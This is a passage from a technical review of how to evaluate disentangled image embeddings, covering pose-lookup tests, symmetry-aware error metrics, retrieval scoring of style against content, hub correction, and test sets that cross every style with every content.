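| CC-VAE | 54.9° | 27% | 81.5° | 18% |
| LORD | 71.3° | 32% | 89.8° | 15% |
| ML-VAE | 75.6° | 27% | 80.6° | 19% |
| Altered copies alone | 80.2° | 33% | 84.4° | 21% |
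| ResNet, final features | 85.3° | 28% | 80.7° | 19% |

CC-VAE, LORD and ML-VAE did little better than guessing on chairs, but they had learned pose. When Murphy and colleagues tested them on renders of unfamiliar cars, the median errors were 12.7° for CC-VAE, 9.9° for LORD and 9.3° for ML-VAE, compared with 5.8° for ABC. The methods failed on photographs, which a test on renders alone would not have revealed.

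The comparison favours ABC in several ways. Its network started from weights trained on photographs and received images of 128 by 128 pixels. The three rival methods worked at 64 by 64 pixels, after attempts to scale up the autoencoders failed, and LORD trained on only 200 models per category because it ran short of memory. The table therefore compares whole systems and doesn't show that matching across sets is better than swapping codes when everything else is equal.

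The ResNet's intermediate layer is the most informative comparison, because without it ABC's result on cars would look like a large advance. The layer was not trained to record pose, yet its error on cars was within a degree of ABC's. Training made a much bigger difference on chairs, cutting the median error from 47.7° to 22.1° without any photographs of chairs and to 16.8° with them. The choice of layer also matters, since the ResNet's final features did no better than guessing on cars.

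This baseline also shows that a low lookup error doesn't prove that an embedding isolates pose. The intermediate layer has 16,384 numbers and was not trained to discard the car's model or paint. Lookup succeeds if pose affects distance enough for the nearest rendered image to have the correct angle, even if the embedding still contains a lot of other information.

Murphy and colleagues also trained networks to output the pose directly, using pose labels on the renders. An existing method of this kind had median errors of 12.3° on cars and 30.8° on chairs. Adding the ABC loss and some unlabelled photographs reduced these errors to 9.3° and 26.0°. ABC-X lookup was less accurate on cars but more accurate on chairs, even though it was trained without pose labels.

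Putting more images in each training set helped on cars, but the largest sets made the results on chairs worse. Murphy and colleagues presume that some of the extra factors larger sets bring into the embedding are unrelated to pose and interfere with the lookup.

### Flipped cars and symmetric tables

A car looks roughly the same from the front and the back. Kicanaoglu, Tao and Smeulders (2018), in *Estimating Small Differences in Car-Pose from Orbits*, explain that only small, scattered details distinguish the two views. A network that misses them may estimate the angle well except for a flip of 180°.

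The median error can hide such flips. If 70 of 100 photographs have an error of 10° and the other 30 have an error of 180°, the median is 10° but the mean is 61°. *Pose Estimation Errors, the Ultimate Diagnosis* (Redondo-Cabrera, López-Sastre and colleagues, 2016) examines a neural network with a similar gap on Pascal3D+ cars, where its median error was 13.6° and its mean error was 36.1°.

Some large errors are not flips. Redondo-Cabrera and colleagues found that, across eleven kinds of object, 5% of that network's estimates were more than 165° off and 22% were off by 30° to 165°. For ABC-X, 27% of the car photographs had errors above 30°. The median and the thresholds don't show how many of those were flips, but a histogram of the errors would.

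Some objects look the same when flipped, so the flip isn't a mistake. *3D Pose Estimation and 3D Model Retrieval for Objects in the Wild* (2018) gives the examples of a boat with identical ends and a round table, and points out that the usual Pascal3D+ scoring accepts only the annotated pose. In *PoseContrast* (2021), the largest errors in horizontal angle came from such objects, including boats that look the same after half a turn and dining tables that look the same after a quarter turn.

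Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, correct for this by taking the smallest error over all the rotations S_n that leave the object looking the same:

$$d_{\text{sym}}(R_a,R_b)=\min_n\, d(R_a,\,R_bS_n)$$

With this correction, an estimate that is 90° off for a square table has an error of zero. The correction should not apply to cars, because their front and back differ in ways that matter in traffic.

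Another response is to report several possible angles. If an image fits 0° and 180° equally well, their average points sideways and is certainly wrong. Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *ANGLE*, train a network that takes the image features and a random number, and produces a different angle for each draw. If θ is the true angle and Θ and Θ* are two independent draws, a simple form of the loss is

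$$\mathbb{E}\,d(\theta,\Theta)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,d(\Theta,\Theta^{*})$$

The first term pulls the draws towards the true angle, and the second spreads them out. With a suitable distance, such as the straight-line distance between points on a circle, the expected loss is lowest only when the draws follow the true distribution. For an ambiguous image, the draws would then fall around both angles.

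### A codebook for each shape

Symmetry also limits how far a network can separate pose from shape. A cup with a handle needs different pose codes for its left and right views, while a plain bottle needs the same code for both because the views are identical. Wen, Li and colleagues (2022) conclude in *DISP6D* that no single codebook can work for both objects.

Their method splits an autoencoder's code into a shape code and a pose code, each with 128 numbers. A contrastive loss pulls each image's shape code towards a stored vector for its object. Another block of the network takes a shape code and a rotation, and predicts the pose code for that shape at that rotation. Training pulls this prediction towards the encoder's actual pose code. Unlike ABC, the method needs the true rotation of every training image, which is known because the images are all renders.

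Given a photograph of a new object, DISP6D computes a shape code and a pose code. It then uses the shape code to generate pose codes for 5,000 rotations, which takes 0.04 seconds, and selects the rotation whose pose code is most similar to the photograph's.

Wen and colleagues tested the role of the shape code on photographs of bottles, bowls, cameras, cans, laptops and mugs. When all objects shared one codebook, the average precision for estimates within 10° was 15.7 out of 100. Generating the codebook from the shape code raised it to 30.9. At a threshold of 20°, it rose from 36.9 to 64.4.

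The pose code itself transferred well to new shapes. On a set of 30 industrial parts, Wen and colleagues trained the method on 18 and built the codebooks from 3D models of all 30. Given the correct location of each part in the image, the method estimated 66.1% of poses correctly for the familiar parts and 64.4% for the new ones. It was less accurate at estimating the poses of cameras with flat lenses, whose front and back look alike.

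The cup and bottle also show that some leakage is unavoidable. The cup's pose code changes as the cup turns, while the bottle's stays the same. The two objects therefore have different distributions of pose codes, and a probe could partly distinguish them. Forcing the distributions to match, as per-class matching does, would either remove real information about the cup's pose or create differences between identical views of the bottle.

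### Viewpoint in current vision models

General-purpose vision models have advanced since that ResNet, and *PoseBench* tests 31 of them by lookup, without further training. It has 162 renders of each of 125 objects. Each query is either a render left out of the search or one of 20,042 photographs. The method matches each small patch of the query to the most similar patch in a render, then averages the similarities of the good matches.

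Of the five best matches, 7.7% were more than 90° off when the queries were renders, and 44.2% were when the queries were photographs. The move to photographs is thus still a serious problem, even though this test is easier in one respect than the one on Pascal3D+. Each search covers only renders of the query's own object, so the features don't have to ignore differences between objects.

As with the ResNet, the best layer was often not the last. For renders, 22 of the 31 models did best about 45% of the way through the network. For photographs, 18 did best at about 70% or at the final layer. Yeasmin and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between precise pose and robustness to changes in appearance. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) likewise found that pose information was strongest in intermediate layers and often lost in the final embeddings.

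Model size mattered less than the kind of training. On photographs, the small version of DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, scored 0.777 out of 1 for ranking renders by pose. The giant version of DINOv2, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.771, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both models learn without labels by matching different crops of the same image. Switching from renders to photographs lowered the final-layer ranking score by 21% for the DINOv2 family and by 40% for DeiT III, a family trained to classify labelled images.

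DINOv3 also came first in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), but the task there was to identify the same parts of an object from new angles. Features that change little as the object turns do well on that task, so it doesn't measure how well features record the angle.

Other studies train a linear probe to read the pose. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, reports that probes using only 900 video frames explained about 70% of the variation in the rotation of household objects for every model tested. For head pose, the result depended on how the probe combined the image patches. With DINOv2, a plain average over patches explained 53% of the variation, while a learned weighting explained 89%. A poor score for an averaged embedding may therefore be due to the averaging rather than a lack of pose information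 in the model.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) probed the vision encoders of three models that answer questions about images, testing on objects left out of the probes' training. For coarse categories of rotation, the probes scored 28.4 to 38.9, while probes trained on random labels scored slightly below zero. Accuracy fell as the categories became finer.

A probe can also succeed by using simple clues in the image. Ding (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Training Cameras* with rendered pairs of spheres whose centres stayed at the same pixels while the camera moved. Linear probes on eight frozen models learned to predict the viewing direction from images taken within one range of camera positions. A comparison network received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. The table gives the average error on new camera paths.

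| Input to the probe | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Features of seven models | 2.1° to 4.5° | 6.2° to 8.3° |
| Features of Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Measured spheres and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Inside the training range, the measurements worked about as well as the models' features. Only the test outside it revealed a difference.

The result did not carry over well to scanned household objects. In a single scene, a probe could still predict the direction to within a few degrees inside the training range. But the features encoded direction along different axes for each pair of objects, so a probe trained on one pair did not transfer reliably to another. This resembles the reference ambiguity, since the convention for the angle differs from pair to pair.

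## Retrieval tests: what the nearest neighbours share

Pose lookup checks whether the nearest neighbour has the right angle, but not whether it also shows the same kind of car. A retrieval test scores the neighbours for the unwanted factor as well as the wanted one. For an embedding of slant, it has five steps:

1. Freeze the network and embed a set of labelled digits that it didn't train on. This set is the gallery.
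2. Choose queries from the gallery at random.
3. For each query, take the query itself and any near-duplicates out of the gallery.
4. Rank the other images by their distance to the query.
5. Count how many of the nearest images share the query's slant and how many share its digit, and compare both counts with chance.

Choosing queries at random keeps a researcher from picking the ones that look best. Near-duplicates would raise both scores in any embedding, since two copies of an image share everything. Ashton (2026) checked for them in *Style or Signature?* by computing the cosine similarity of every pair among 320 paintings, with 0.95 as the threshold for a closer look. The most similar pair, at 0.949, turned out to be two different paintings by Joan Miró.

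### Recall, precision and average precision

Precision at k is the share of the k nearest items that match the query. Recall at k has two meanings. In classical information retrieval, it is the share of all matching items that appear among the k nearest, so if ten images contain a cat, recall at 1 can't exceed 10%, as *SearchAD* (2026) notes. Papers on learned embeddings often use the term for the share of queries with at least one match among the k nearest, a discrepancy *STIR* (2023) points out. The recall figures below use the second meaning, so recall at 1 is the same as precision at 1.

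If a random item matches with probability p, chance precision at k is p for any k, but chance recall at k is about 1 − (1 − p)^k. With four equally common slants, chance recall is 25% at k = 1 and 94% at k = 10, so a recall at 10 of 95% for slant would be barely above chance.

Average precision takes the whole ranking into account. For one query, it is

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i}[\text{item } i \text{ matches}]\cdot P(i)$$

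where R is the number of matching items in the gallery and P(i) is the precision among the first i items. If two items match and they come first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision is the mean over all queries.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, recommend ending the sum at rank R, the number of items that match the query. In their example, a query has ten matching items, and the nearest item retrieved is right but the next nine are wrong. Recall at 1 is 100%, while their score is 10%.

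### A gallery of 1,000 digits

Suppose the gallery contains ten digits in four slants, with 25 images of each combination. For any query, 249 of the other 999 images share its slant and 99 share its digit. A random neighbour would therefore match the slant about 25% of the time and the digit about 10%. The table gives recall at 1 for three imaginary embeddings.

| Embedding | Same slant | Same digit |
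|---|---|---|
| Isolates slant | 95% | 10% |
| Entangled | 95% | 95% |
| Holds only the digit | 25% | 95% |
| Chance | 25% | 10% |

The slant score doesn't distinguish the first two embeddings. In the entangled one, the nearest neighbour of a right-leaning 3 is usually one of the 24 other right-leaning 3s, which counts as a success for slant, so only the digit score shows the entanglement.

The digit score isn't enough either, because an embedding that placed images at random would also score 10%. *Disentangling Content and Style via Unsupervised Geometry Distillation* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2019) reports only the digit score for a style code trained on coloured digits. Recall at 1 for the digit was 10.25% with the style code and 99.96% with the content code. The style code's nearest neighbours evidently reveal little about the digit, but without a score for colour, the result doesn't show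 that they share a style.

Scoring a longer list of neighbours helps in some cases. Suppose an entangled embedding groups images by digit first and by slant within each digit, and otherwise orders them at random. The 24 images nearest the query share both factors with it, and the next 75 share only the digit. About 62 of the 249 nearest share the slant, which is 25%, or chance, even though recall at 1 is 100%. But if the embedding groups by slant first and by digit within each slant, all 249 share the slant and the slant score is perfect at any length, so the digit score is still necessary.

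The number of queries limits how small a leak the test can detect. With 200 independent queries and a chance level of 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a digit score of 12% would not be evidence of leakage.

### Searching the whole gallery or only other classes

A researcher can also remove every image of the query's own digit before searching. In the example, this leaves 900 images, of which 225 share the query's slant, so an image picked at random still has a 25% chance of sharing it.

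This search shows whether the embedding represents slant in the same way for every digit. If the entangled embedding does, its slant score stays near 95%. If each digit has its own zero angle, as in the reference ambiguity, the score falls, reaching about chance if the zero angles are unrelated. A search of the whole gallery misses this fault because it can return neighbours of the same digit.

The other-class search can't detect leakage of the digit, such as the offset that the ABC loss ignores, because every candidate shows a different digit from the query. The two searches test for different things, so a claim of isolation needs both.

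Ashton applied the same idea to paintings from four movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist. Movement was the wanted factor and artist the unwanted one. Ashton embedded the paintings with a frozen CLIP model, trained on images and captions, and assigned each painting the most common movement among its five nearest neighbours. The table gives the accuracy with and without the artist's other works in the gallery.

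| Movement | Whole gallery | Without the query's artist |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 0.975 | 0.850 |
| Impressionism | 0.938 | 0.900 |
| Cubism | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| Surrealism | 0.713 | 0.513 |
| Overall | 0.869 | 0.766 |

The same embeddings identified the artist, out of 32, with 46.6% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing. Some of the success at naming movements could therefore come from recognising painters. Arshile Gorky is the clearest case. The embeddings attributed 90% of his paintings to him, but when his paintings were removed from the gallery, they assigned only 20% of them to the right movement.

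Not all of the ten-point fall is due to the embeddings recognising painters, though. Removing an artist takes ten paintings out of the right movement and none out of the others, which lowers the chance level from 24.8% to 22.6%. It also removes the paintings most likely to be close to the query in style. Across the 32 artists, Ashton found essentially no correlation between how recognisable an artist was and how well the embeddings placed their works by movement.

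The search can instead look for leaked content by excluding the query's own style. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) trained networks to tell Bible translations apart, then used linear maps trained to bring matching passages together to search one translation for the passage matching a query from another. The search found the right passage more than 70% of the time when each translation had supplied different passages for the networks' training, but less than 10% of the time when all had supplied the same passages. A network therefore keeps the content if it can use it to identify the style, and otherwise gradually loses it.

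Neighbours can also share properties that nobody set out to test. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) checked whether a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). With CLIP, 70.0% did, compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. If the two types were equally common, chance would be 50%. A test of an embedding's slant and digit would miss a property like camera type.

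### Measuring the slant of unlabelled digits

*Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) provides software that measures the slant, stroke thickness, stroke length, width and height of MNIST digits from their pixels. The software enlarges each image by a factor of four, converts it to pure black and white, and reduces the digit to a skeleton, a thin line along the middle of the stroke.

The length of the skeleton estimates the length of the stroke. Thickness is twice the average distance from the skeleton to the nearest edge. Slant is an angle:

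$$\alpha=\arctan\left(-\frac{S_{12}}{S_{22}}\right)$$

Here S₂₂ is the variance of the ink's vertical position, and S₁₂ is the covariance between its horizontal and vertical positions. The ratio S₁₂/S₂₂ is the ink's average sideways shift per row down. If the ink moves 0.27 pixels to the left with each row, the digit leans forward by about 15°. To measure width and height, the software fits a parallelogram that leans with the digit, because an upright box would make slanted digits seem wider.

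These measurements can be scored in two ways. The first compares the average difference in slant between a query and its neighbours with the average difference between random pairs. The second divides the slants into four groups of equal size and counts how many neighbours fall in the same group as the query. About 25% would do so by chance, as in the example.

*LeapFactual* (2025), a method for explaining image classifiers, still uses the Morpho-MNIST measurements and reports errors relative to the true value. Relative error can mislead for slant because a nearly upright digit has a true slant close to zero, so even a small error can be very large in relative terms. Reporting the difference in degrees avoids this problem.

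The measurements also depend on the digit. Castro and colleagues note that 1s are much narrower than other digits and have shorter strokes. An embedding that perfectly isolated stroke length would therefore place many 1s together and score above 10% for the digit. Measured slant also depends on the digit, because the formula describes the whole shape. The stem of a 7 runs from upper right to lower left, so a 7 can have a forward slant even in upright handwriting. The fair baseline for the digit score is therefore the score from a search by the measured value itself.

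### Pixel distance as a baseline

Two right-leaning 3s of similar size overlap in many pixels, so a search on the raw images already finds neighbours that share some style. An embedding should do better than this baseline, either by matching style more often or by matching the digit less often.

In *Style Memory*, Wiyatno and Orchard (2018) compared the two kinds of search. They trained a classifier with 16 extra outputs, used as a style code, and a decoder that redraws the image from the class and the style code. For two digits and two letters, they counted how many of the 97 nearest images belonged to each class. The last column gives the approximate count expected if all the classes were equally common.

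| Query | Items counted | By pixels | By style code | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3s | 76 | 46 | 10 |
| 5 | 5s | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 | 0s | 54 | 25 | 10 |
| S | Ss | 52 | 6 | 4 |
| P | Ps | 47 | 17 | 4 |

The style code reduced the influence of class in every case, but often left much of it. The digit 3 still had almost five times as many 3s among its neighbours as expected by chance. Wiyatno and Orchard call the style code "class-agnostic", which fits the letter S much better than the digit 3. Four queries are too few to estimate an average, and without a measure of slant or thickness, the counts don't show that the neighbours share a style.

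The pixel baseline has its own biases. More than half of the neighbours it retrieved for the 5 were 0s, presumably because the shapes overlap.

Yasutomi and Tanaka examined neighbours only by eye. On MNIST, the neighbours in their style code "tended to simply be similar data", and they called for quantitative tests. Comparing these neighbours with nearest neighbours in pixel space, and scoring both sets for shared slant and digit, would show whether the code captured anything beyond overall resemblance.

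### Choosing a distance

Retrieval tests usually rank neighbours by straight-line distance or cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, both give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the embeddings. Otherwise the rankings can differ. For example, if a network encodes stroke thickness in the length of the embedding, thickness affects straight-line distance but not cosine similarity.

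The safest distance measure is the one that the training loss used. When Ridgeway and Mozer compared losses in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, they used straight-line distance for an embedding trained with it and cosine distance for embeddings trained on a sphere. Using a single measure for all of them could have favoured one loss over another.

Retrieval only requires that the similarities rank the candidates for each query correctly. Treating similarity as an absolute score is harder to justify, because a rule such as "a similarity above 0.8 means the same style" also requires 0.8 to mean the same thing for every style.

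Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested this for a widely used embedding of artistic style. For each artist, Frochte computed the median similarity among the artist's own works and subtracted the highest median similarity to any other artist's works. The result was negative for 20 of 89 artists, meaning that their works were more similar to another artist's than to one another. Each artist had only 10 to 27 works, and the 95% interval was entirely below zero for just three of the 20, so the overall rate is more reliable than the list of which artists scored below zero.

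The failures also occurred with generated images. In a test with four image generators, the intended artist ranked first for 88 of the 95 images whose artist had a positive result, and for 1 of the 92 whose artist had a negative result.

### Hubs

A hub is an item that appears among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, often with no real resemblance to them. One way hubs arise is through differences in length. In a space with many dimensions, two random embeddings x and y are nearly at right angles, so

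$$\|x-y\|^2\approx\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2$$

For a given query x, the first term is the same for every candidate, so the candidates with the shortest embeddings are nearest whatever the query is.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, show that points spread evenly over a sphere produce no hubs, even in many dimensions. They attribute hubs to uneven density, which draws neighbours towards the crowded regions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) overstates this by describing hubs as a general consequence of high-dimensional geometry.

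Salvy and colleagues found hubs, items that appear in unusually many nearest-neighbour lists, in all 17 combinations of model and dataset they examined. In the mildest case, DINOv2 on a standard collection of photographs, the 1% of images listed most often appeared in lists of five neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images never appeared. For DINOv3 on the same photographs, the top 1% appeared eight times as often as the average image, and 20% never appeared.

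Hubs, items that are the nearest neighbour of many unrelated queries, can make style and content look better separated than they are. If a left-leaning 3 is a hub, it matches its queries' slant about 25% of the time and their digit about 10% of the time, which moves both scores towards chance. The digit score may then be low because of hubs, even though the rest of the embedding still groups images by digit. Counting how often each gallery item appears as a neighbour would reveal the hubs.

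Scaling every embedding to length 1 helps only partly. On average, it reduced the popularity of the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0 times the mean. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) does better, at 3.2 times. It adjusts the similarity for how crowded each item's surroundings are:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r(x)-r(y)$$

where r is an item's average cosine similarity to its own nearest neighbours. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and an r of 0.78, while a better match has a similarity of 0.76 and an r of 0.60. Leaving out r(x), which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.82 and the better match 0.92, so their order reverses. An iterative method that Salvy and colleagues tested removed hubs almost entirely.

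Frochte found that the CSLS correction reduced the errors caused by crowding, but artists from the same tradition still overlapped in all four models tested.

### When a linear map changes the result

The University of Toronto's *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing* shows how much the result can depend on the distance used. A style-transfer network redraws each of 1,000 photographs of objects in the style of each of 1,000 paintings, producing a million images. Five frozen vision models, including CLIP and DINOv3, embed the images as vectors of 768 numbers.

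With plain cosine similarity on embeddings from the late layers, recall at 1 for style was under 1% for all five models. The researchers then trained a linear map from the 768 numbers in each embedding to 256, using style labels to pull images of the same style together. With the mapped embeddings, recall at 1 rose to about 88%. The original embeddings therefore already contained information about style, but it had little influence on which images were closest.

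The low score is less surprising than it looks, because each photograph occurs only once in each style. An embedding that always retrieved another version of the query photograph would never match its style, and would score 0%. Chance would be about 0.5% here, not 25%, if the 200 styles held out from training were equally common. A score under 1% therefore shows that distance in the embedding didn't depend mainly on style, but it reveals little about how much style the embedding contains.

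The 88% figure also does not show that the map isolated style. The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* reports that maps with more outputs and maps on later layers retrieved style better overall, but more of the images they retrieved by mistake showed the same class of object as the query. The researchers take this as a sign that content still leaks through. The styles also all come from a single network that changes the average and spread of certain image features. A linear map may detect those changes more easily than the differences between real paintings.

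A two-dimensional example shows how a linear map can have this effect. The first coordinate records the digit and the second the slant, with a right-leaning 3 at (0, 1), a left-leaning 3 at (0, 0) and a right-leaning 7 at (10, 1). The nearest neighbour of the right-leaning 3 is the left-leaning 3, so retrieval fails for slant. A linear map that keeps only the second coordinate puts the right-leaning 3 and 7 at the same point, so retrieval succeeds.

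A digit score at chance doesn't prove that an embedding has isolated style, because the embedding may still contain information about the digit. Suppose an embedding records slant as a continuous number, and we add a coordinate equal to the digit divided by a million. The extra coordinate is too small to affect the ranking, so the digit score stays at about 10%, but multiplying that coordinate by a million recovers the digit every time. Retrieval tests only which factors determine distance, which is enough for someone who just wants to search by slant.

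## Test data in which every style occurs with every content

A high retrieval score for style is weak evidence that an embedding captures style if each style in the gallery appears only with its own content. Suppose painter A paints only harbours and painter B paints only portraits. An embedding that records only the subject will put the harbours together and the portraits together, so every painting's nearest neighbour will be by the same painter. Adding more harbours by A and portraits by B doesn't help, because the subject still predicts the painter.

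Pairing every style with every content removes this shortcut. The table describes three imaginary collections of 100 paintings. The last column shows how often someone who knew only a painting's subject could name its painter.

| Collection | Painter A | Painter B | Painter named from subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subjects | 50 harbours | 50 portraits | 100% |
| Partial overlap | 40 harbours, 10 portraits | 10 harbours, 40 portraits | 80% |
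| Crossed | 25 harbours, 25 portraits | 25 harbours, 25 portraits | 50% |

In the middle collection, both painters paint both subjects, but guessing the painter from the subject is still right 80% of the time. The combinations also have to occur in equal proportions.

Content can account for much of a style score. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the author of a scientific abstract with 53.2% accuracy. After a language model rewrote the abstracts in a neutral style from their outlines, accuracy was still 31.0%, far above chance.

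### Bible translations with a controlled overlap

Bible translations express the same content in different words, and the verse numbers show which passages match. *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible* (2017) assembled 34 versions for this reason. Liu and colleagues used seven English translations to vary how strongly content predicts style. They measure the overlap as

$$\alpha=1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

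where C is the passage, S is the translation and H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before reading the text. If each passage occurs in only one translation, the passage determines the translation and α is 0. If every passage occurs in every translation, the passage reveals nothing about the translation and α is 1.

To set α to 0.4 for two translations with 100 passages each, Liu and colleagues include 40 passages in both and give each translation 60 of its own. A text drawn at random then has a 40% chance of being a shared passage, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about its translation, while an unshared passage leaves none. The average uncertainty is 0.4 bits out of a possible 1, so α is 0.4. For the three collections of paintings, with the subject as C, α would be 0, 0.72 and 1. Even in the collection where α is 0.72, the painter can be guessed correctly from the subject 80%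 of the time.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, to distinguish the American Standard Version from Darby's translation. They trained a classifier at each of six overlap levels and tested each classifier at all six, always on new passages. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for the lowest and highest overlap levels. Guessing would score 50%.

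| α in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| 1.0 | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained at α = 0 had the best score on data like its own training data, but did little better than guessing when content no longer predicted style. The classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at all six levels. Someone who compared the classifiers only on data matched to their training data would wrongly choose the one trained at α = 0.

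Content helps even with passages the classifier has never encountered, probably because Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in sequence. If the passages were in biblical order, one translation received mostly earlier books and the other mostly later ones, so names and topics would identify the translation even in new passages. Random assignment would also give an α of 0, but the translations would differ much less in topic. The measure counts exact passages and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, does not account for how closely different passages are related.

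With five translations, the accuracy of the classifier trained at α = 0 fell from 96.0% to 52.1%. Guessing would give 20%, so the classifier had learned some style along with the shortcut.

The search for matching passages described in the previous section used linear maps from a layer of 256 numbers in these classifiers. It succeeded more than 70% of the time after training at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time after training at α = 1. Some content may remain even at α = 1, because the success rate expected by chance is much lower than 10%. The Bible has about 31,000 verses, or 6,200 passages of five verses, so a search of only the tenth reserved for testing would succeed by chance about 0.2% of the time.

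After 20 passes through the data, the search succeeded less than 20% of the time for the classifier trained at α = 1 and more than 80% of the time for the one trained at α = 0. This difference arose without any loss that penalised content, such as those used to remove class information from a style code.

At every overlap level, a single direction accounted for more than 94% of the variation in the 256 numbers. The content that the maps recovered must lie largely in the remaining variation, where an ordinary nearest-neighbour search could easily miss it. The dominant direction also limits what we can conclude about style embeddings from the experiment, because a classifier for two translations needs only enough style to tell them apart and can discard most other stylistic differences along with the content.

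### Real paintings grouped by artist

*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), the style embedding in which Frochte found 20 artists whose works were closer to another artist's. CSD starts from CLIP and is trained on 511,921 images with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. One loss pulls together the embeddings of images that share a tag. Another pulls together the embeddings of flipped, rotated and resized copies of the same image. The training avoids colour changes and blur because they would alter the style.

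These images do not show every style with every content. Two harbour scenes by the same painter share a tag, so the model can lower its loss by encoding the harbour as well as the brushwork. The main test, on WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists, has the same problem. A query image's nearest neighbour was by the same artist 64.6% of the time with CSD and 59.4% with CLIP. CSD often confused Monet, Loiseau and Sisley, who all painted many landscapes.

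Somepalli and colleagues also ran two tests that control better for subject matter. In one, the queries showed kinds of objects that weren't in the gallery, and a correct match had to have the same broad style as the query, such as clip art or painting. CSD scored 78.3% and CLIP 74.0%, compared with 20% for chance. So CSD's advantage doesn't depend entirely on matching subjects, at least for styles this broad.

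In the other test, an image generator supplied the queries and the gallery held real images. When the prompt named only an artist, CSD found a match for that artist 24.5% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a dog, this fell to 4.9%, and CLIP's score fell from 22.3% to 2.3%. The scores could have fallen because the embeddings relied on the artists' usual subjects or because the generator failed to paint dogs in the artists' styles, and the test can't separate these explanations.

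Ruta, Canet Tarrés and colleagues (2023) point out in *ALADIN-NST* that artists tend to specialise in certain subjects, such as faces or character design, so a group of images that people have checked for a shared style may also share content. Ruta and colleagues therefore built a test set by having software redraw the same 100 photographs in each of 400 styles.

The test reversed the ranking of earlier style embeddings. ALADIN-ViT, the newer version of ALADIN, scored a mean average precision of 13.1 out of 100 for style, compared with 48.9 for the original. But it scored higher at finding images with the same content, at 11.1 against 6.2. An embedding that Ruta and colleagues trained on redrawn images scored 85.6 for style and 1.5 for content, where chance would be about 1.0.

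### Learning from every combination

Painters don't all paint the same subjects, so software is also used to generate training images that show every subject in every style. *SCFlow* used the image generator ControlNet to redraw 10,000 photographs in each of 51 styles, from cubism to cyberpunk, guided by a rough sketch of each photograph. It used 70% of the photographs for training, each in all 51 styles.

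The network works with CLIP embeddings. Write z(c,s) for the embedding of content c in style s. Each training example has a start, x₀, with one reference for the content and one for the style, and an end, x₁, with two copies of the combination:

$$x_0=[\,z(c_i,s_*),\;z(c_*,s_j)\,],\qquad x_1=[\,z(c_i,s_j),\;z(c_i,s_j)\,]$$

The stars mark arbitrary choices. The network receives a point between x₀ and x₁, x_t = (1−t)x₀ + t·x₁, and learns to predict the direction v = x₁ − x₀ by minimizing squared error. Following this direction forwards merges two references, and following it backwards splits a single image into a content code and a style code.

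A short derivation shows why the backward step separates them. Squared error is lowest when the network predicts an average. With a perfectly trained network and a single backward step, which is SCFlow's default, the result is

$$x_1-v(x_1,1)=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_1]$$

The first half is the embedding of content i averaged over all the styles, and the second half is the embedding of style j averaged over all the contents. Because every style occurs with every content, the averages for cubism and cyberpunk cover the same contents and can differ only in style. If all the cubist images showed harbours, the average for cubism would encode harbours as well as the style.

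SCFlow's developers tested the codes by sorting them into clusters and comparing the clusters with the true labels. They used a score that is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. For the 51 styles, SCFlow scored 0.87, CSD 0.72 and CLIP 0.40. For 200 contents, SCFlow scored 0.84, CLIP 0.54 and CSD 0.33.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, found that SCFlow's codes still leak into each other. Their method, CAtFM, uses the predicted direction to estimate both ends of the path:

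$$\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v,\qquad \hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v$$

A contrastive loss then pulls together the content halves of examples that share content, and another pulls together the style halves of examples that share a style. The table gives recall at 1, in percent. The first two columns use 3,000 new contents in the 51 training styles. The third uses queries in 14 new styles, with the training styles also in the gallery. The margin loss row gives results for a purely contrastive method trained on the same generated images.

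| Method | Style, new contents | Content, new contents | Style, new styles | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.6 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 68.1 |
| CSD | 57.4 | 49.1 | 43.7 | 67.4 |
| Margin loss | 88.3 | 94.2 | 50.9 | 41.8 |
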